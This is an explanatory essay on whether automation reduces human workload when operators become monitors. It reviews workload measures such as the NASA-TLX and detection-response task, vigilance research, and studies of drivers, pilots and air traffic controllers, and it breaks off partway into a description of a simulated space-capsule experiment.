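# Does automation lower workload when it turns operators into monitors?

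## The claim that automation frees capacity, and the terms needed to test it

When a driver switches on Autopilot in a Tesla, the car takes over the steering and speed, and the driver's job changes from driving to supervising. Tesla tells customers that the system, used properly, "reduces your overall workload as a driver". The company also tells them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any moment. A Tesla executive put this more strongly in a letter to US senators, quoted by Highways News in *Tesla says autopilot requires "constant monitoring"*, which said the company's driver-assistance systems "require the constant monitoring and attention of the driver". Both claims may be true, but constant monitoring is also work, so whether Autopilot lowers a driver's workload depends on how much work the monitoring takes.

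Many other jobs have changed in the same way. Airline pilots watch an autopilot, air traffic controllers work with software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close, doctors read visit notes drafted by an AI system, and programmers review code written by AI agents. People usually justify automation partly by the capacity it frees, but someone still has to watch the machine or check its output, which also takes capacity. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued for more than forty years about the net effect on capacity.

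### What workload means

*Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council study of air traffic control, found no agreed definition of workload. Researchers had used the word for the demands of a task and for a person's effort, performance, mental and physical state, and own sense of effort. Anyone testing whether automation frees capacity has to distinguish these, because automation can change one without changing the others.

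Task demand is what a task requires, regardless of who does it or how hard they try. A bend in the road demands the same steering from everyone who takes it at the same speed. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that meeting the demand takes up, so the same bend can be a heavier workload for a learner than for an experienced driver. Workload can also rise for the same driver while the demand stays the same. *Driver state and mental workload*, a chapter on how to assess drivers, describes how a driver in a poor state must put in more effort to drive as well as usual.

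People also adjust how much they take on. When traffic builds up, a controller may spend less time on each aircraft, drop less important tasks, ask a colleague to take something over, or keep aircraft out of the sector. Workload can then hold steady as traffic grows, so comparing workload with and without a machine can miss the effect of both the traffic and the machine.

Felt workload is workload as the person rates it, usually on a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, which runs from 0 to 100. Spare capacity is what the person has left for other tasks. Researchers usually infer it from performance on a second task, such as the detection-response task (DRT), in which people press a button at each signal while doing the main job.

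How much capacity automation frees depends on how capacity works, and theories differ on this. The simplest formula, time-line analysis, divides the time a person's tasks take by the time available. Forty-five seconds of work in a minute gives a workload of 75 per cent, and anything over 100 per cent means overload. For a driver who must watch the road without a break, the formula gives 100 per cent whether or not the car steers, so automating the steering would free nothing. But drivers can hold conversations while they watch the road, so the formula can't be quite right. According to one theory of attention, people have a single pool of mental resources that they can use for any task, while according to another they have several, such as separate ones for seeing and hearing. The National Research Council panel gave the example of a controller who can easily talk to a pilot while scanning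 the radar but not while listening to another controller, which fits the theory of several pools. If that theory is right, a car that steers frees drivers' hands but much less of their visual attention, which would help with some second tasks and hardly at all with others.

### Monitoring and checking

Monitoring means watching a process run to notice when to step in. Checking means examining a finished output, such as a note or a piece of code, before accepting it. The process sets the pace of monitoring, and monitoring continues even when nothing is happening. Checking has an end, and the person doing it can, at least in principle, slow down, but the amount of checking grows as the machine produces more.

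Monitoring takes mental work as well as looking. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report on airliner cockpits, give the example of a pilot monitoring fuel. The aircraft is flying at 200 miles an hour and is 100 miles from its destination, so it has half an hour to go. It burns 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50, but the tanks hold only 40. No single instrument shows the shortage, so the pilot has to do the arithmetic to find it. Automating the flying, even perfectly, does not remove this work.

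### Four stages of automation

The National Research Council panel defined automation as a device or system that does, wholly or partly, something a person used to do. Under this definition, the label stops applying over time. The electric starter motor replaced the hand crank and saved people the cranking, and nobody now thinks of it as automation or monitors it. The hard cases are those where a machine does much of the job but a person is still responsible for the result.

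How much is left for that person depends on which parts of the job the machine does. Researchers commonly divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In air traffic control, radar gathers the positions of aircraft. Software can analyse these, along with heading and speed, to calculate how long two aircraft have before they meet. It can also choose a new heading for one of them and carry out that choice by sending the instruction to the cockpit over a data link. The panel's second report, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), instead counts analysis as part of gathering information.

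The panel used a ten-level scale for choosing actions. At level one the computer offers no help. Further up it offers a set of options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At level five it acts on its suggestion if the person approves, which is called management by consent. At level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, which is called management by exception. At level ten it acts without regard to the person. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does across the four stages.

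A single car can mix these arrangements. Tesla's lane-change feature waits for the driver to confirm with the indicator, which is management by consent. The lane-keeping steers continuously until the driver intervenes, which is much closer to management by exception. Management by consent interrupts the driver more often, and a driver who gives consent properly has to look at the next lane anyway. Management by exception leaves the driver less to do and makes it easier to do nothing at all. These distinctions are not enough to predict workload in a real job. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent some twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, think models built on levels of automation have little value for predicting performance in such work.

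### The five premises

If doing a task by hand takes a share M of someone's capacity, and supervising the machine that does it takes a share S, then automation frees M − S. (This pretends that there is one pool of capacity, but it will do for a start.) People who expect automation to free capacity are assuming that S is small, and quite a lot else besides. Spelled out, the assumptions are these:

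1. Watching a task takes less effort than doing it.
2. What automation removes from one task becomes capacity for others.
3. A low workload rating shows that the monitoring is cheap.
4. Relief comes when the operator is busiest.
5. The capacity saved is not filled with more work.

These premises are plausible, and the designers of early automated systems had reasons for their optimism. Wiener and Curry described three forces behind cockpit automation at the end of the 1970s: microprocessors had become cheap and small, airlines wanted to save fuel and labour, and investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error. Engineers had long hoped to eliminate that error by removing the human. Wiener and Curry credited autopilots and warning systems with real benefits for both workload and safety. They wrote that designers and pilots were very willing to give the autopilot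 control during cruise so that the crew could do other things, which is essentially the second premise. In their guidelines, they also told designers to use automation to keep peaks of task demand from becoming excessive, so they wanted relief at the busy moments but did not assume that automation would provide it then.

They also had doubts about the monitoring. A crew member who no longer flies the aircraft becomes a monitor and supervisor, and monitoring generally comes second to events that need immediate attention, so a busy pilot will tend to drop it first.

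### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the best-known argument against the designers' hopes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper deals mainly with process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room. It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient, wants them out of the system, and automates every task he or she can work out how to automate. The operators get whatever tasks remain, whether or not people do them well. These are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

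Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill fades without use. An operator who has spent a year watching may be inexperienced by the time something fails, and may overcorrect and make the plant oscillate. Since the plant is probably in an unusual state at that moment, the operator ought to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Automation has instead pushed toward less skill and more load, and by taking over the easy parts of the job it can make the hard parts harder.

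Bainbridge thought that monitoring, though it looks easier, was in some ways worse. She cited laboratory research on watchkeeping to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep up effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens on the display. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

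Her deeper objection is that the operator must judge the computer's decisions, which she called an impossible task. The company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, weighing more factors by more exact rules. The operator therefore can't check in real time that it is following those rules correctly. The most anyone can ask is that the operator judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by.

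Bainbridge's point about attention concerns long watches for rare faults, whereas a doctor reading a drafted note has something to read every time. Her point about speed concerns a process that is running now, whereas a finished document stays the same while someone reads it. Her point about judgement still applies despite these differences, and it seems to me the most relevant to AI systems whose users ask for things they could not do alone. But it concerns whether people can do the monitoring, which is a separate question from how much effort the monitoring takes. On workload itself, Bainbridge called relief by computers a complex issue and concluded only that automating does not necessarily remove the difficulties.

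Later writers also objected to leaving operators with whatever tasks remain after automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the term "automation abuse" for the practice, by designers and managers, of automating without regard to the consequences for human performance, which makes the operator's role a by-product. More recently, *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software developer's blog essay, applied the 1983 paper to offices where AI agents do the work and a person watches in case something goes wrong.

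### Why there is no single answer

Each of the five premises can fail while the others hold. For example, supervising a car that steers itself might take less effort than steering, but if the driver must still watch the road, the driver can't use the saved effort to read a message.

Operators can also shift so much capacity to other tasks that they stop monitoring. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines crew approaching Miami put their aircraft on autopilot while they dealt with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The autopilot freed them to work on the bulb, as intended. It then disengaged, the aircraft began a slow descent, and the crew flew into the ground without noticing that they had left their altitude. If asked a minute earlier, they might well have rated the monitoring as undemanding. A low rating is therefore to be expected both when monitoring is easy and when the operator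 has stopped doing it.

The timing of the savings also matters, because the average workload over a flight could fall while the busiest ten minutes got worse. An autopilot may save a crew effort over the ocean, when they already had spare capacity, and then need reprogramming during the approach, when they were fully occupied. Wiener later called this clumsy automation. Less work is not always better in quiet periods either. The National Research Council panel warned that too little to do can be as harmful as too much, since bored controllers are less alert when an emergency arrives.

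Even when monitoring is easy and automation frees capacity at the right times, more work can fill that capacity. This was close to the purpose of automation in air traffic control. Airlines wanted more flights through the same airspace, but a controller's workload limits how many aircraft a sector can take. Making sectors smaller was only a partial solution, because controllers must then spend more time coordinating with one another. If better tools let each controller handle more aircraft, and the extra aircraft arrive, the controller may end the shift as tired as before. In that case, passengers and airlines benefit, so the automation may have been worth buying, but it has not reduced the controller's workload.

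## Felt workload and spare capacity: two quantities that can move apart

Researchers can't measure workload directly, so to find out whether a new tool makes a controller's job lighter, they ask people how loaded they feel, give them a second task to see how well they manage it, or record signals from the body. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, found that these measures often disagree and sometimes move in opposite directions. The measures therefore don't all track a single quantity, and two research teams can study the same machine, both measure properly, and reach opposite conclusions about workload.

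### Ratings: the NASA-TLX

Hart and Staveland published the NASA-TLX in 1988, partly because people's ratings of the same task varied so much. It has since become the standard workload questionnaire. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reproduces the effort question, "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" On the performance scale, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure, so a higher number is worse on all six scales.

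The simplest total, the raw TLX, is the mean of the six ratings. The original version weights the ratings. The person goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that they think has more to do with workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The weighted total is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

Suppose an operator does a job by hand, then does it with automation, and gives these ratings (the numbers are invented):

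| Scale | Manual | Automated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 55 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Performance | 30 | 25 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 45 | 3 |
| Frustration | 30 | 60 | 5 |
| Raw mean | 40 | 35 | |
| Weighted mean | 47.3 | 48.3 | |

Automated work has the lower raw score, 210/6 = 35 against 240/6 = 40 for manual work. But this operator picked frustration over every other scale. The weighted score for manual work is (4 × 70 + 0 × 10 + 1 × 40 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 60 + 5 × 30)/15 = 710/15 = 47.3. For automated work it is (4 × 55 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 20 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 45 + 5 × 60)/15 = 725/15 = 48.3, so automated work has the higher weighted score.

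A difference of one point is too small to show that automation raised this operator's workload. Treating the raw score's drop of an eighth as a cut in workload would be just as misleading. Five of the ratings fell and frustration doubled, so the job is now easier but more irritating. Both totals hide that change in the kind of load, which anyone trying to improve the system would need to know about.

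Most researchers who modify the questionnaire drop the weights. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the weighted score with the raw, unweighted one. The raw score was more sensitive to differences between tasks in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". She thought the six separate ratings were one of the questionnaire's continuing strengths, because designers can use them to find the source of a problem.

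A more basic worry is that averaging assumes ten points is the same amount of load anywhere on any scale. The ratings may give only an order, in which 60 for frustration is worse than 30 by some unknown amount. If another operator, just as frustrated, would have marked 95 instead of 60, the raw mean for automated work would be 40.8, and manual work would have the lower mean. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) criticize the questionnaire for the level of measurement its scales achieve in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*.

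Matthews and colleagues add that the items cover demands, effort and performance, which theorists distinguish from workload itself. The person must also give a single rating, from memory, to a task whose demands varied, and peaks can have too much influence on it. An operator who watched a quiet screen for an hour and had one alarming minute may mostly be rating that minute. Matthews and colleagues still think ratings have proved useful for detecting dangerous levels of demand and for predicting whether an operator can take on extra tasks.

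### Second tasks: the DRT

In the detection-response task, people respond to lights, tones or buzzes on the skin that come at random intervals of three to five seconds. Researchers measure response time and the share of signals caught. They discard responses faster than 100 milliseconds as accidental and count those slower than 2,500 milliseconds as misses, then compare the scores with and without whatever they are studying.

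The test does respond to mental load. In *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, Young, Hsieh and Seaman had people do an easy and a harder version of a spoken memory task. The harder version slowed responses to a buzz by 90 milliseconds in the laboratory and 135 on the road. In *Using Past and Present Indicators of Human Workload to Explain Variance*, people tracked several moving objects on a screen while doing a modified DRT. Those who responded more slowly before and during a trial went on to track the objects worse, even after the researchers allowed for the trial's difficulty and past performance.

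The detection-response task is awkward for studying automation, though. ISO's *Detection-response task (DRT) for assessing attentional effects of cognitive load in driving* (2016) mainly covers activities that drivers do alongside controlling the car, such as operating the media player, but researchers who compare manual with automated driving use the test to study control of the car itself. Matthews and colleagues describe how a driver might press the button more slowly in a bend than on a straight road. The bend may take up attention, or the driver's hands may be busy with the wheel. If the hands are the cause, automating the steering could speed up responses without freeing any attention.

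The result also depends on which kind of capacity the signal uses. If people have several separate pools of capacity, a flash of light will compete with watching the road more than a tone will. And researchers can't fully control how people divide their effort between the button and the job.

### Heart, pupil and brain

Physiological measures don't require anyone to stop work to fill in a form. Under mental load, the heart beats faster and is usually thought to beat more evenly. The pupils widen, and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, shows more of the fast rhythm known as beta. All these signals also respond to other things. Heart rate rises with movement and emotion, pupils widen in dim light, and people differ in which signal reacts most, so researchers have to compare each person with their own resting state.

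The signals disagree even after careful correction. Matthews and colleagues report an experiment in which readings from five physiological sensors and people's ratings were largely independent of one another. They also describe four simulator studies of jobs such as running a nuclear plant and operating unmanned vehicles. In every study, harder tasks raised the ratings and changed at least one bodily signal, but different signals changed in different jobs. In some cases harder tasks made the heartbeat less even and reduced beta, the opposite of the textbook pattern.

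### Why ratings and performance part

Hancock sorts the possible results into associations, where two measures move together; insensitivities, where one changes and the other doesn't; and dissociations, where they move in opposite directions. The best-known attempt to explain dissociations is Yeh and Wickens's *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (1984), which builds on the theory that people have several pools of mental resources.

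On their account, performance depends on how much effort a person puts in, how efficiently that effort produces results, and whether the tasks compete for the same pool of mental resources. Felt workload depends mostly on total effort, and especially on the load on working memory, since people can report only what they were conscious of. They therefore predict that two easy tasks should feel harder than one hard task, even when people do them better, because coordinating them takes conscious effort. Anything that makes people try harder should improve their results and raise their workload ratings. When two tasks compete for the same pool, performance should suffer much more than the ratings suggest.

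Yeh and Wickens tested this in three experiments. People used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, or held a short list of characters in memory and judged whether a new item was on it, or did both at once. The researchers made each comparison with three different methods of putting ratings and performance on a common scale, so every three tests share the same data. Compared with one hard task, two easy tasks felt worse than performance on them warranted in 26 of 30 tests. Extra effort produced the predicted split between ratings and performance in 7 of 9. The prediction about competition held in only 15 of 36, though no test came out significantly the other way. Yeh and Wickens also expected ratings to be more sensitive to the load of perceiving and thinking than to the load of responding, but only 2 of 12 tests supported this and 5 went against it.

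Yeh and Wickens added a symbol that showed where the cursor was heading, a simple form of automation in which the machine does some of the analysis. The symbol greatly improved people's tracking, but their workload ratings showed much less benefit, probably because they now had two things to attend to. Yeh and Wickens warned that a designer who went by ratings might abandon displays of this kind. Wickens and Yeh (1988) later published the theory in much the same form in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*.

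The experiments compared workload ratings with performance on the main tasks, so applying their results to spare capacity takes one more inference. Responding to a buzz is also a task, and performance on it should suffer when the main job competes for the resources it needs. If ratings are barely sensitive to that competition, two jobs can feel equally heavy and still leave different amounts of attention for the buzz.

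White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, found a similar gap between felt workload and spare capacity with AI. Twenty computer science students read short Java programs, half of them with the Gemini chatbot available on a second screen, and then took a quiz without it. Their responses to a buzz were 11.2 per cent slower with the chatbot, and still 6.9 per cent slower during the quiz. NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly, and quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4.

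White and colleagues conclude that the students did not accurately perceive the effort they were spending. That is possible, but the students filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, so their ratings partly covered a stage that was the same in both conditions. Twenty people are also too few to rule out a modest difference in the ratings. Hancock would call this result an insensitivity, because one measure changed and the other didn't. It also differs from the 1984 pattern, in which a second thing to attend to raised ratings more than it damaged performance. The theory explains why the measures can diverge, but it doesn't yet reliably predict in which direction when the second thing is a machine. Stapel and colleagues found the clearest case of outright dissociation in 2019, among drivers supervising partial automation.

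### Why a slow response is ambiguous

Drowsiness slows people's DRT responses, although researchers usually interpret slow responses as a sign that the main job has used up the person's capacity. Sleep researchers have long used slow responses to measure drowsiness in a nearly identical test, the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button at each signal for about ten minutes, with no other task.

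When someone is supervising a machine, either explanation is plausible. The supervisor may be working hard to keep track of the system, or may have too little to do and be drifting off. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, shows how much this ambiguity has affected driving research. Biondi's own team found slower responses in partly automated cars and interpreted them as low workload and fading vigilance. Another team found slower responses along with more alpha activity in the EEG, a rhythm associated with relaxation, and concluded that the drivers were drowsy. Two other teams also found slower responses under automation but concluded that the drivers were more heavily loaded. Response times alone could not show which interpretation was right, and Biondi admits that his team based theirs on the literature they had chosen to work from.

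Ratings don't settle the question either, because people often rate long, uneventful watches as hard work. Biondi recommends considering the person's experience and the task's complexity, and collecting other measures that could count against the researcher's favoured explanation.

### What a fair comparison needs

When workload is compared with and without a machine, people should produce the same amount and quality of output in both conditions. Otherwise a change of pace can hide the machine's effect on workload, as it may when controllers hurry through heavy traffic. Matthews and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers reported less effort when the lanes were wider, although they drove considerably faster. If a doctor with a drafting tool sees two more patients a day, or signs notes with more errors, a workload comparison has to account for that.

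A study also needs a baseline without the automation, preferably from the same people. Half of them should start on each version, because Hart notes that a person's rating of one task shifts with the task just before it. Hart also notes that few researchers have even proposed a score at which workload becomes too high, so a NASA-TLX score of 40 means little alone.

The comparison needs both a rating of felt workload and a second task to measure spare capacity, since either measure can change without the other. For supervisory work, it also needs a way to tell overload from drowsiness, such as an EEG or a question about sleepiness.

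Finally, the trial has to last long enough. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, one group drove manually and another used automation, and both did the DRT at six stages of the drive. Their response times were nearly the same at the first stage, so a short trial would have found no difference. Drivers using automation were about a quarter slower at the fourth and sixth stages, but there was no significant difference at the fifth, so a single measurement late in the drive could also have been misleading.

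## Is watching a task easier than doing it?

People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, even though watching looks like the lighter job because their hands are idle and little goes wrong. Research on this began with a wartime problem. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more radar blips from German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of later research, detections in Mackworth's test fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Later researchers found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, with many other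 displays. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

In a typical vigilance task, a person watches a screen that shows much the same thing over and over, and presses a button when it looks slightly different. Only 2 to 5 per cent of the events are signals. Psychologists used to regard such tasks as tedious but undemanding. They attributed the decrement to underarousal, meaning that the watcher has too little to do, becomes less alert and starts to miss signals. If they were right, watching takes very little effort and the first premise holds, though the person may watch poorly.

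### The case that vigilance is hard work

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed the evidence against the view that watching is easy. People rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and the ratings rise when the task requires more processing. People also report less engagement and more distress after these tasks, especially difficult ones. Warm and colleagues think this happens because continuous attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than people can replenish it.

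Questionnaires can't show whether mental resources are running down, so researchers also looked for physical signs. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes experiments that used ultrasound to measure how fast blood flowed through the main artery on each side of the brain. Active brain tissue produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases the flow. In one experiment, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. Some looked for pairs in which one line was longer than the other. Others looked for pairs in which both lines were slightly longer than usual, which they could judge only by remembering the usual length. Detections and blood velocity fell together in both groups, and velocity was higher in the group that had to use memory. Velocity stayed level in people who looked at the same display with nothing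 to find, so looking at a screen for half an hour did not by itself cause the fall.

Another of the experiments comes closer to automation. People spent 40 minutes watching a simulated air traffic display for aircraft on a collision course, and some of them heard a recorded voice say "look" shortly before one was due. Detections held steady when the voice was always right. They fell over the watch when it was right 80 or 40 per cent of the time, and fell furthest when there was no voice. When the aircraft were faint, blood velocity on the right side of the brain followed the same order at the end of the watch, highest with the perfect cue and lowest with none. The researchers think people with a perfect cue could rest until they heard it, while everyone else had to keep watching. A machine that detects problems for people can therefore save them effort, but if it is right only 80 per cent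 of the time, they still have to do much of the watching.

The blood-flow evidence has two weaknesses. The first is that in a 12-minute version of the task, detections fell while blood velocity and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm and colleagues suggest that 12 minutes may be too short for a decline to show. That is possible, but it means people can start missing signals without any measured sign that their mental resources are shrinking. The second is that blood flow should also fall if watchers gradually stop trying. Comparing them with the people who had no signals to find can't rule this out, because those people had no effort to withdraw.

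The drop in detections over time also doesn't prove that watching is hard. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes many studies in which watchers could tell signals from other events as well at the end as at the start, but became less willing to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. The ability to tell the two apart seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and rapid events.

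### Effort or mindlessness

Ian Robertson and colleagues had proposed instead that repetition makes watchers "mindless", meaning that they slip into a routine and withdraw their attention without noticing. Robertson's group designed a task to encourage this, in which people press a button for every ordinary event and hold back when they see a signal. If the group is right, that task should feel less demanding than the standard one.

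In 2003, Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Sixty-four students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes, each alone in a soundproof chamber without a watch or phone. Every three seconds, a picture of a part, drawn as a large dot between two small ones, appeared for a fifth of a second. In a damaged part, one small dot was half a centimetre too far out. Each student saw 1,000 parts, 50 of them damaged. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, as in a standard vigilance task, and the other half pressed it for good parts, as in Robertson's version. At the end, half of each group filled in the NASA-TLX, and the other half repeated a stress questionnaire they had completed before the task.

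Detections fell over the watch in both groups, more steeply in the standard task. Students who pressed for good parts wrongly rejected 15.8 per cent of them, against 3.0 per cent in the standard task. Both groups rated their workload near the upper end of the scale, with almost identical averages. Both also finished more distressed and less engaged than the questionnaire's norms. The frequency of their thoughts about the task and how well they were doing it rose from slightly below the norm to about half a standard deviation above it, whereas mindless watchers should have had such thoughts less often.

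Brief lapses in attention could explain these results, because a student who keeps drifting off and refocusing might well call the task hard. The results are hard to reconcile with students having stopped paying attention for most of the 50 minutes. Only 16 students in each group rated workload, and only once, at the end.

Some vigilance tasks get lower workload ratings. In *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004), people watched or listened for changes in the length of a signal for 40 minutes. Their total scores fell in the middle of the NASA-TLX in both conditions, and their frustration rose steadily with time. Part of the score for a long watch may therefore reflect annoyance rather than mental work. The workload of watching seems to vary, and the high scores in Grier's experiment may be largely due to parts that vanished after a fifth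 of a second.

### Why sustained attention costs effort

The cause of the vigilance decrement is still an open question after more than 75 years of work, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* divides the theories into two groups. Overload theorists, such as Warm, think that watching drains a limited resource, and they point to experiments in which accuracy fell faster when people also had to hold locations in working memory. Underload theorists think that watching demands so little that people respond automatically and their attention lapses.

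A third account is based on opportunity cost. As Casner and Schooler (2015) summarise it in *Vigilance impossible*, a study of airline pilots, people estimate how often a task will need their attention and what else they could do with it, and let their thoughts wander when watching seems a poor use of it. A recent finding on feedback fits this account fairly well. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that telling people from time to time how they were doing reduced the decrement, to a degree that depended on their cognitive ability. Feedback shouldn't restore a depleted resource, but it could make watching seem more worthwhile. It might also help people use a limited resource more efficiently, however, so the result doesn't decide between the accounts.

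*Functional imaging of time on task* (Orsini, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even tasks lasting around ten seconds draw on sustained attention, so short spells of monitoring may also take effort.

Whether watching a task is easier than doing it depends partly on which theory is right. Overload theories imply that supervising a machine can take a large share of someone's capacity, while underload theories imply that it takes little but that people do it badly. On the opportunity-cost account, the effort depends on what else the person could be doing, so monitoring may take more effort when people automate a task in order to get on with something else.

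### Watching and doing compared

Even if vigilance is hard work, doing the job by hand may be harder. Most vigilance studies compare one watching task with another, so they have no manual baseline for their workload ratings. Grier and colleagues did have separate groups of students sort playing cards by suit, and those students rated the workload near the bottom of the scale. But the sorting lasted four minutes, compared with 50 for the watching task, and was included to show that the questionnaires could detect a difference, so it can't be used to tell whether inspecting parts takes more effort than making them.

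Saxby, Matthews and colleagues compared driving a simulated car with watching it drive itself in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013). In their first study, 108 students took a simulated drive of 10, 30 or 50 minutes. Some drove normally, some drove through gusts of wind that forced them to keep correcting the steering, and some sat in a fully automated car and watched for a warning that the automation had failed. The watchers rated their workload lowest, the normal drivers rated it higher, and those who drove through wind rated it highest. Longer drives brought higher ratings among the normal drivers but not among the watchers. The watchers were no more distressed than the normal drivers, although their engagement fell the most.

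This is fairly good evidence for the first premise, especially because the research team included Warm and Matthews, who had argued that vigilance is hard and stressful. Automation reduced workload much more when it replaced driving on the windy road than on the calm one. In a second study, with 168 students, stronger gusts and more interesting scenery, the only significant difference in workload that the researchers reported was between driving through wind and watching.

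The watchers also had an unusually easy job. They only had to notice whether one of two red diamonds at the top of the screen turned into an arrow, which never happened. A driver supervising a real car may get no such warning and has to judge the steering against the road, so the study probably overstates how much supervising would lower that driver's workload. The drawback of watching appeared at the end of the second study, when everyone drove manually for four minutes and a parked van pulled out in front of them. The students who had been watching braked and steered more slowly than the others and were more likely to crash.

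Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, compared watching traffic with directing it among professional controllers. The US Federal Aviation Administration expected to give airlines more freedom over their routes, which might leave controllers monitoring traffic instead of directing it. The controllers worked half-hour simulations with moderate or heavy traffic, directing the aircraft as usual in some and only watching, without talking to anyone, in others. They reported lower workload when they only watched, and described the simulations in which they directed traffic as more difficult.

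The controllers also took in less when they only watched. They were slower to answer questions about the traffic, particularly when it was heavy, and afterwards they could place fewer aircraft correctly from memory. The slow answers could also mean that they had little spare capacity, but the memory test suggests that they knew less about the traffic. They believed they were as aware as ever. The number and length of their glances hadn't changed, so they seem to have kept looking at the screen while absorbing less of it.

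In both comparisons, watching the task felt easier than doing it. Neither experiment used an unrelated second task, such as the DRT, so they measured felt workload but not spare capacity.

### Laboratory watches and real ones

Critics of vigilance research object that the laboratory creates the problem. Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, argues that watchers who detect less over time are adapting sensibly to a bad situation that someone else has forced on them. Hancock compares this decline to an illness caused by medical treatment, and thinks the compulsion also helps explain the stress. If Hancock is right, ratings from laboratory watches may reflect dull, compulsory displays more than supervision in general.

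Real monitoring differs from laboratory vigilance tasks. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) checked published experiments on drivers' vigilance for 18 features of the classic tasks. On average, the driving experiments had 36 per cent of these features, compared with 64 per cent for vigilance experiments outside driving. Part of the gap may come from incomplete reporting, because the driving papers did not specify 46 per cent of the features.

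But automation often creates the conditions that Hancock criticises. An employer who puts someone in front of a reliable machine in case it fails imposes a dull watch on them. Hancock concludes that designers should remove the need for such watches, which gives us little reason to think they take little effort.

Another difficulty, according to Casner and Schooler, is that people with real monitoring jobs rarely just watch. They put 16 experienced Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator and had them act as the monitoring pilot, who must call out altitudes as the aircraft descends. The pilots missed 25 per cent of the callouts. Their performance didn't decline over flight segments that averaged 16.5 minutes, probably because they seldom watched without a break. They made 82 per cent of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42 per cent when they were talking or operating equipment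 as a callout came due.

Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36 per cent of the time it had nothing to do with the flight. During the approach to the airport, the pilots fitted most of these thoughts into the gaps between callouts. The earlier descent had few gaps, but their minds wandered anyway, and there they made 68 per cent of the callouts that came before a report of wandering thoughts, compared with 91 per cent of those that came before a report of thinking about the flight.

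The same pilots also took turns as the flying pilot, using the highest level of automation. In both roles they largely watched the automation work, and they spent similar amounts of time on other tasks. Yet their thoughts were off the flight 41 per cent of the time as monitoring pilot and 21 per cent as flying pilot. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role may make pilots feel less involved. Mind-wandering presumably makes a watch more bearable, so real monitors may well find their work easier than laboratory subjects do, though partly because they monitor less. Casner and Schooler collected no workload ratings, so their study can't show how much effort the pilots saved by letting their minds wander.

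## Does automating one task free capacity for the others?

Lower workload on one task matters mainly because the operator has other tasks. A pilot who leaves the altitude to the autopilot should have more attention for the radio, the weather and the fuel. Researchers test this with simulations in which people do several tasks at once. They automate one task, then measure whether people do the others better and whether they rate their overall workload as lower.

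### Faults in a space capsule

In a typical set-up, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) trained 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system normally kept the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range by itself. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the minute the repair took. The students also had to click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute and remember to log the carbon dioxide reading every minute.

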